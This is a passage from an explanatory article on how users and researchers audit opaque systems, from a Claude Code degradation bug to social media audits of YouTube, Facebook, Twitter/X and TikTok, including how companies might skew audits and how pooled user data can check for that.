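5. **Compare new and old conversations.** To find the March bug, members could have started identical sessions, left a random half idle for 61 minutes, and then given all of them the same task.
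6. **Restore one setting at a time.** This includes the former effort level and, where possible, an earlier version of the app. Changing everything at once may fix the problem without revealing the cause.
7. **Try the API and another provider.** These checks cost money, so a few tasks that reliably show the problem are enough.
8. **Split the reports.** The group should compare members by version, settings, subscription and length of idle time, including members who never had the problem.
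9. **Send the company examples it can trace.** In a forum thread, *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, users were asked to reproduce the problem in a new chat and supply the session's identifier. Cherny could check the effort setting and find the turns without reasoning because a user had supplied such identifiers.

The company may fix the problem without naming the part that failed. In May 2026, OpenAI said it had fixed two faults affecting GPT-5.5 in Codex, but according to Editor J's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, it did not say whether the faults were in the infrastructure, the routing or the system prompt.

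## How audits of social media platforms have held up

Outsiders could check their theories about Claude Code because Anthropic published a postmortem. Social media auditors have been working for longer, and in a few cases they could check their findings because a company admitted a fault, ran its own experiment or released its code.

### Mozilla's volunteers and YouTube

In 2020 Mozilla released RegretsReporter, a browser extension that let people report YouTube videos they regretted watching. According to Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021), 37,380 people installed it, and 1,662 of them filed 3,362 reports. The extension also counted the videos each volunteer watched, so Mozilla could calculate reporting rates, which is impossible with an ordinary complaint form.

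The most quoted result was that 71% of the reports concerned videos YouTube had recommended. That is weak evidence against the recommendations, because YouTube has said they drive at least 70% of viewing time. If people regretted recommended videos as often as other videos, roughly 70% of reports would still concern recommended ones.

The rates are more informative. Volunteers reported 13.9 of every 10,000 recommended videos they watched and 9.6 of every 10,000 they found by searching. But people who search have chosen the subject themselves, so they might regret fewer videos even if YouTube's recommendations worked well. Reports were 60% more frequent in countries where English is not the main language. Mozilla suspected that YouTube polices other languages less well, but acknowledged that people in some countries may report more readily than people in others.

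Mozilla's rate of 13.9 reports per 10,000 views measures something different from YouTube's estimate that about 17 of every 10,000 views are of videos that break its rules, although Mozilla took some reassurance from how close the two figures are. Research assistants reviewed a third of the reports and estimated that only 12.2% of the reported videos were ones that YouTube should not host or recommend under its own rules. Counting only those videos lowers Mozilla's rate to about 1.7 per 10,000.

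YouTube's removal of videos provides a little ground truth. By June 2021, 189 of the recommended videos that volunteers had reported were no longer on YouTube, and YouTube had removed several of them for breaking its rules. Those removals confirm that YouTube recommended some videos it later judged unacceptable, but they don't show that its recommendations were worse than its search results.

Mozilla's second study, in 2022, could support a stronger claim because it randomly assigned volunteers to groups. *Meager and inadequate* explains that the extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube. The button did nothing for one group, and for each of four other groups it sent YouTube a different one of the site's own feedback signals. Mozilla then measured how often YouTube recommended videos similar to ones the volunteer had rejected. Assistants judged the similarity of about 40,000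 pairs of videos, and a model trained on their judgements estimated the rest.

Mozilla's *Does this button work?* reports a study of 22,722 participants. The most effective signal, "Don't recommend channel", prevented 43% of the unwanted recommendations. Removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%, "Dislike" 12% and "Not interested" 11%.

In Deccan Herald's *YouTube's dislike button rarely shifts recommendations, researchers say*, a YouTube spokesperson defended the controls, saying that they "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because doing so could create echo chambers. This fits Mozilla's measurements quite well, and YouTube and Mozilla mainly disagree about what the buttons are for. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), which audited TikTok's controls with fake accounts, similarly notes that a button can have a detectable effect that is still smaller than users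 expect.

The intended effect of the "Don't recommend channel" button is clearer. After people pressed it, the share of recommendations from the rejected channel fell from about 0.4% to 0.1%. Mozilla could not rule out that some of the remaining recommendations appeared because people had gone back to the channel themselves, though it thought this unlikely to explain all of them.

### The Markup's paid panel on Facebook

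The Markup, a newsroom, paid people to let software copy their Facebook feeds for a project called Citizen Browser. The Markup's *How We Built a Facebook Inspector* (2021) describes the project as an attempt to watch what Facebook recommends to a demographically diverse panel. Between December 2020 and early March 2021, 2,601 people contributed data, according to The Living Library's *How We Built a Facebook Feed Viewer*.

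After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, The Markup found that very few news stories about it had reached both the Trump voters and the Biden voters on its panel. This is a difference in rates between groups, and the groups' feeds would differ under almost any ranking rule because Trump and Biden voters have different friends and follow different pages. The Markup's *How We Built a Facebook Feed Viewer* (2021) cautioned readers against treating such comparisons as proof.

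A simpler finding held up better. Facebook told Congress in October 2020 that it had stopped recommending political groups, but the panel's data showed that it was still doing so, as Digiday's *The Markup and Mozilla will track Facebook tracking its (opted-in) users* recounts. In February 2021, Facebook told Senator Edward Markey that technical problems were to blame. By then it had announced that it would keep political groups out of its recommendations permanently.

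Facebook had promised that something would not happen, so The Markup needed only a few authentic records to show that it had happened, not a representative panel or a theory of how Facebook chose groups.

Digiday reports that Facebook changed its code in a way that temporarily made the panel's feeds harder to collect. Facebook did not shut the panel down, though it did shut down the New York University extension that year.

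### Three studies of the feed on Twitter and X

To find out what a ranking algorithm does, an auditor needs to know what users would have seen without it. Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems*, compared people's feeds with everything their friends had posted, "friends" being the accounts a person follows. An extension recorded the feeds of 463 volunteers, who had mostly heard of the study through French newspapers, radio and online adverts. The researchers then used Twitter's API to find out what the friends had published. Their measure is

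amplification = (share of the group's posts shown) / (share of all friends' posts shown) − 1.

Suppose a user's friends publish 1,000 posts and the feed shows 200 of them (20%). If friends with few followers published 50 of the 1,000 and the feed shows 20 of those (40%), their amplification is 0.4/0.2 − 1 = +100%.

| Posts by friends | Amplification | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts with fewer than 576 followers | +98% | 35% to 183% |
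| Accounts with more than 110,000 followers | −10% | −17% to −3% |
| Accounts in the user's own community | +100% | 44% to 175% |
| Posts with insults, threats or obscenities | +49% | 38% to 61% |

The political results depended on the volunteers' own politics. Those on the left and centre-left saw 21% more posts from like-minded friends than expected from how much those friends posted, and 31% fewer from right-leaning friends. Those on the centre-right saw 24% fewer posts from like-minded friends and 88% more from friends further to the right, but this group had only 33 volunteers.

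Some of these effects might arise without any ranking. Members of a community often live in the same time zone and post while the user is awake, so even a chronological feed would probably show more of their posts.

**Twitter's own experiment.** Twitter had a better comparison group, a random set of users, nearly two million in all, from whom it had withheld the algorithm since 2016. Ferenc Huszár and colleagues used this group in a study published in 2022. The Next Web (2022) reported that in Canada the algorithm amplified Conservative politicians' tweets by 167% and Liberals' by 43%. In the UK, the figures were 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. The differences were significant for parties as groups but not for individual politicians.

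This does not contradict the French results. Twitter measured how far politicians' posts spread among all users, including people who did not follow them, while Bouchaud and colleagues measured which posts users saw from the accounts they followed. The French study also took place after Elon Musk had bought the company.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that obtained a comparison group without the company's help. X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, so in summer 2023 the researchers paid 4,965 Americans to use one of the two, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. Several hundred participants also ran an extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Because both feeds came from the same person at the same time, whom people follow and when they log in cannot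 explain the differences between them.

Conservative posts were 2.9 percentage points more common in the algorithmic feed, liberal posts were 1.0 point more common, and posts from news organisations were 15.5 points less common. The conservative tilt agrees with Twitter's earlier experiment, which used a different method and took place under a different owner. That agreement probably makes the tilt the best-supported finding about this feed. An algorithm that promotes whatever attracts engagement could produce the same tilt, so the finding doesn't show that anyone designed the algorithm to favour conservatives.

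Users who moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed also became slightly more conservative in their opinions on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations. Moving the other way had no detectable effect on opinions. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after switching it off. They acknowledge that people who choose a chronological feed may also respond differently.

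This result means the French study may understate the algorithm's total effect. Bouchaud and colleagues used friends' posts as a neutral baseline because users had chosen their friends. But in the American experiment, seven weeks of the algorithm raised the share of conservative accounts' posts in people's chronological feeds by 9 points, so the baseline is itself partly a product of the algorithm.

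### What the released code confirmed

Twitter published part of its recommendation code on 31 March 2023. The company said this would let outsiders "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users".

The code fits some of the French results. Twitter's engineers stressed that the system sorts users into communities, and the volunteers did see more posts from their own. But Bouchaud and colleagues ran that test because the engineers had mentioned communities, so the match confirmed something in the code and did not independently confirm an earlier audit finding.

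The preference for toxic posts is a better test, because the code contains no rule for it. According to documentation published with the code, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like in a post's score. Bouchaud and colleagues found that toxic posts drew more than twice as many replies per view as other posts. A system that rewards replies could therefore promote toxic posts without anyone intending it.

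One result seems to contradict this explanation. The feed showed 97% fewer of the posts with the highest reply rates than their number would predict. Bouchaud and colleagues suggest that Twitter stops recommending popular posts to make room for new ones. Low exposure could also cause the high reply rates. If Twitter shows a post to hardly anyone except the author's close contacts, who reply often, the post will get many replies per view.

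The code also contained a rule that the French study did not test. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) reports that in 2023 this rule multiplied the scores of paying "Blue" subscribers by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. An auditor with several hundred feeds might have detected an effect that large, but only by recording who had paid.

Bekavac and Mayer examined the version X released in 2025, which has roughly 615,000 lines of code. They started from the finished feed and traced each decision back to whatever produced it. The trail ended outside the release in 13 places, including the model that predicts how users will react to a post. The system turns those predictions into a score:

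score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(repost) + …

All 30 weights in the release are set to zero. With those values, every post would score zero, so X must use different weights when the system runs. The release therefore shows which kinds of engagement X can reward, but not which ones it does reward.

The explicit boosts for subscribers no longer run in the 2025 version. The hidden model instead receives paid status as one of its inputs, and outsiders can't tell whether it raises a post's score. X also added its language model, Grok, which can label posts as spam, low quality, or politically left or right. According to a comment in the code, the political label does not affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicts this.

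Auditors who read code can also mistake one rule for another. X's 2025 release still includes old components that no longer do anything. They refer to 36 settings that are missing from the release, and an auditor who did not check which code runs could have reported these settings as secrets, or described rules that X had abandoned. Outsiders also cannot confirm that X uses the published code. Bekavac and Mayer conclude that finding out which features affect the feed also requires observing the system in operation, which users can do by pooling their observations.

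### Why YouTube audits disagreed

Some audits found that YouTube leads people towards extreme videos, and others found that it hardly does. The results differ partly because YouTube changed its policy between audits. In 2019 it began recommending fewer videos that come close to breaking its rules.

The studies also used different kinds of viewers. Muhammad Haroon and colleagues trained 100,000 fake accounts by having each watch videos of one political leaning, then followed the recommendations. Videos from extremist or conspiratorial channels became more common the further the accounts followed them, especially for very right-wing accounts. Annie Chen and colleagues instead recorded what 1,181 Americans watched in 2020. A small group of people did most of the viewing of extremist channels. Many of them already subscribed to such channels or arrived through links on other websites, and YouTube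 rarely recommended the channels to anyone else.

These results are compatible, because recommendations are only one influence on what people watch. For example, YouTube could apply the same policy to three accounts, making 3% of each account's recommendations extreme. A fake account that picks recommendations at random would watch 3% extreme videos, someone who dislikes such videos might watch almost none, and a subscriber to extremist channels might watch 30%.

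Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) separated the algorithm from the user's choices by combining the two methods:

1. They took the viewing histories of real people.
2. Several bots watched the first part of the same person's history, so YouTube had the same information about each.
3. One bot went on to watch what the person had really watched next. The others followed YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule.
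4. The difference between them estimates how far the person's own choices departed from what the recommendations alone would have produced.

On average, the bots that relied on recommendations watched less partisan content than the real people had, and the difference was largest for heavy viewers of partisan videos. This is good evidence against the idea that YouTube pulled typical viewers to extremes after 2019, but it cannot show how people acquired their tastes. If earlier recommendations had led someone to subscribe to a partisan channel, as the X experiment suggests can happen, the method would count later visits to that channel as the person's own choice.

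Mozilla's findings do not show whether recommendations make viewers more extreme, because its volunteers reported any video they regretted watching, from scams to disturbing cartoons. A system can recommend many such videos without having that effect.

Studies of real users and tests with fake accounts have also reached different conclusions about what TikTok responds to. An analysis of histories donated by 347 TikTok users, summarised in *AutoLike* (2025), found that 30% to 50% of videos were personalised, and that liking videos and following accounts had the most influence. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* tested the website with fake accounts in early 2025 and found that the time spent watching a video mattered most.

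TikTok may have changed in between, but the researchers found another possible reason. They used the GDPR to request TikTok's data on their own fake accounts, and the files suggested that in some tests the recommendations might not have taken likes and follows into account. Following someone through the website did not seem to work for ordinary accounts either. The test may therefore have found no effect from follows because of a fault in the website, not because of TikTok's ranking policy. The researchers also warn that a different measure of personalisation could produce completely different findings. No released code or admission from TikTok settles the matter.

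### Evidence that the company supplies or alters

Data from inside a company can cover far more people than any panel, but it can contain errors that researchers cannot see. For several years, Facebook gave academics a large data set on the links its users saw and shared. In 2021, Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino noticed that the data did not match figures in a report Facebook had just published on its most viewed content. Facebook then acknowledged that the data set left out about half of its US users, apologised, and blamed a technical error.

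The missing half were people whose political leanings Facebook could not determine, so the data had a severe selection bias. For example, if 4% of the links seen by politically active users were misleading, and 1% of those seen by everyone else, researchers would have calculated 4%. The true figure would be 2.5% if both halves saw equally many links.

Academics worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, on experiments during the 2020 US election. In one, about 23,000 Facebook users received either the normal algorithmic feed or a chronological one for three months. The chronological feed contained more material from untrustworthy sources, and switching to it had no detectable effect on political attitudes. Many readers took the finding about sources to mean that Facebook's algorithm protects people from misinformation.

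But Facebook had made emergency changes to its ranking around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues argued in 2024 that the published study had not accounted for these changes. They estimated that the changes cut the share of misinformation in the algorithmic feed by at least 24%, so the comparison group had seen less misinformation than it usually would.

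The experiment still correctly measured the gap between the two feeds during those months, because both groups used Facebook at the same time, but it would be a mistake to apply the result to the algorithm that Facebook normally used. The researchers had also acknowledged that an election campaign was an unusual period. Gauthier and colleagues offer a second reason for caution about the findings on attitudes. In their own study, switching the algorithm off did not change participants' views either, although switching it on did.

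**Meta's ad library.** Meta runs a public, searchable library of the adverts on its platforms, which regulators and journalists use to look for scams. On 31 December 2025 Reuters, citing internal documents, reported how Meta had responded when officials in Japan found many fraudulent adverts in the library. Staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people were searching for, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the scams they found. According to Reuters, Meta later used the approach in other countries.

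Meta replied that the searches reduced fraud, because adverts it removes from the library also disappear from its platforms. That is fair for the deleted adverts, but deleting them made the library a poor guide to the remaining ones. If 500 of 10,000 scam adverts match the popular search terms and Meta deletes those 500, the number of scams falls by 5%, but a regulator who repeats the usual searches will find none.

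### Passing an audit without changing the policy

A company can do the same with test accounts if it can recognise them. Meßmer and Degeling (2023), in *Auditing Recommender Systems*, warn that some recommender systems might detect fake accounts and treat them differently. This could happen without any intent to deceive auditors, because platforms routinely look for bots and restrict them.

Suppose the fictional lender overcharges a share v of customers, but never anyone it suspects of being an auditor. It correctly suspects a share t of test accounts and wrongly suspects a share f of real customers. Then

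rate the audit finds = v × (1 − t)
rate customers experience = v × (1 − f).

With v = 20%, t = 90% and f = 1%, the audit finds overcharging in 2% of cases, while 19.8% of customers pay too much. If the auditor's data come from ordinary customers and the lender cannot tell which ones, t equals f and the audit finds the same rate of overcharging that customers experience. The lender can then pass only by overcharging fewer customers, which is what the audit is meant to achieve.

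Augustin Godinot and colleagues proved in 2024 that no method of choosing test questions beats random sampling for estimating a gap between groups if the company's model is flexible enough to fit any set of answers. The company can give fair answers to the questions an auditor is likely to ask and remain unfair everywhere else. Meta's staff were in a similar position because they knew the likely searches.

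Pooled user data allow several checks:

- **Compare real and test accounts.** Send the same request from both at the same time. If 30% of customers but only 20% of test accounts get the higher rate, about 290 independent quotes from each will usually reveal it. New accounts can also get different results for innocent reasons, such as having no history.
- **Look for users' records in the official data.** If an archive omits 10% of the posts people saw, checking 29 randomly chosen posts gives a 95% chance of finding at least one omission. Authors delete posts too, so the auditor should check soon after collection. This check would not have worked on Facebook's faulty data set, which contained totals and no individual users.
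- **Compare the API with the screen.** Jade Garcia Bourrée and colleagues showed in 2023 that this can expose a company that alters only its API's answers, provided the auditor knows how closely the two normally agree. For chatbots they often disagree without any manipulation.
- **Use records from before the audit.** A company can identify people who request their data or install an extension, and could treat them differently from then on. It could not have known years earlier who would volunteer.

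The last check has a weakness, because the company also produces the archives that people donate. Old screenshots are independent of the company, but few users have many of them.

### Level of claim and outcome

None of these audits reconstructed a ranking rule. The most reliable results come from random assignment or from catching a company doing something it had said it would not do.

| Audit | Users | Highest level of claim supported | Later evidence | Effect on the platform |
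|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla on regretted videos | 37,380 | Rates differ between recommendations and searches | 189 recommended videos later came down | None known |
| Mozilla on feedback buttons | 22,722 | The buttons affect recommendations | YouTube said they do not block whole topics | None known |
| The Markup on political groups | Over 2,000 | Some users saw recommendations Facebook had promised to stop | Facebook blamed technical problems | Facebook made its ban permanent |
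| The Markup on riot news | Over 2,200 | Rates differ between Trump and Biden voters | None | None known |
| Bouchaud and colleagues on Twitter | 463 | Rates differ between feeds and friends' posts | Released code fits some findings and cannot test others | None known |
| Twitter's own experiment | Nearly 2 million without the algorithm | The algorithm affects the reach of parties | The 2023 experiment on X also found a conservative tilt | None known |
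| Gauthier and colleagues on X | 4,965 | The algorithm affects feeds and some opinions | Agrees with Twitter's experiment on feeds | None known |
| Facebook's 2020 feed experiment | About 23,000 | The algorithm affected feeds in that period | Emergency measures had altered the normal feed | None known |
| Chen and colleagues on YouTube | 1,181 | Rates differ between subscribers and others | Bots with real histories gave compatible results | None known |
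| Donated TikTok histories | 347 | Rates differ with users' past behaviour | Later tests with fake accounts ranked the influences differently | None known |
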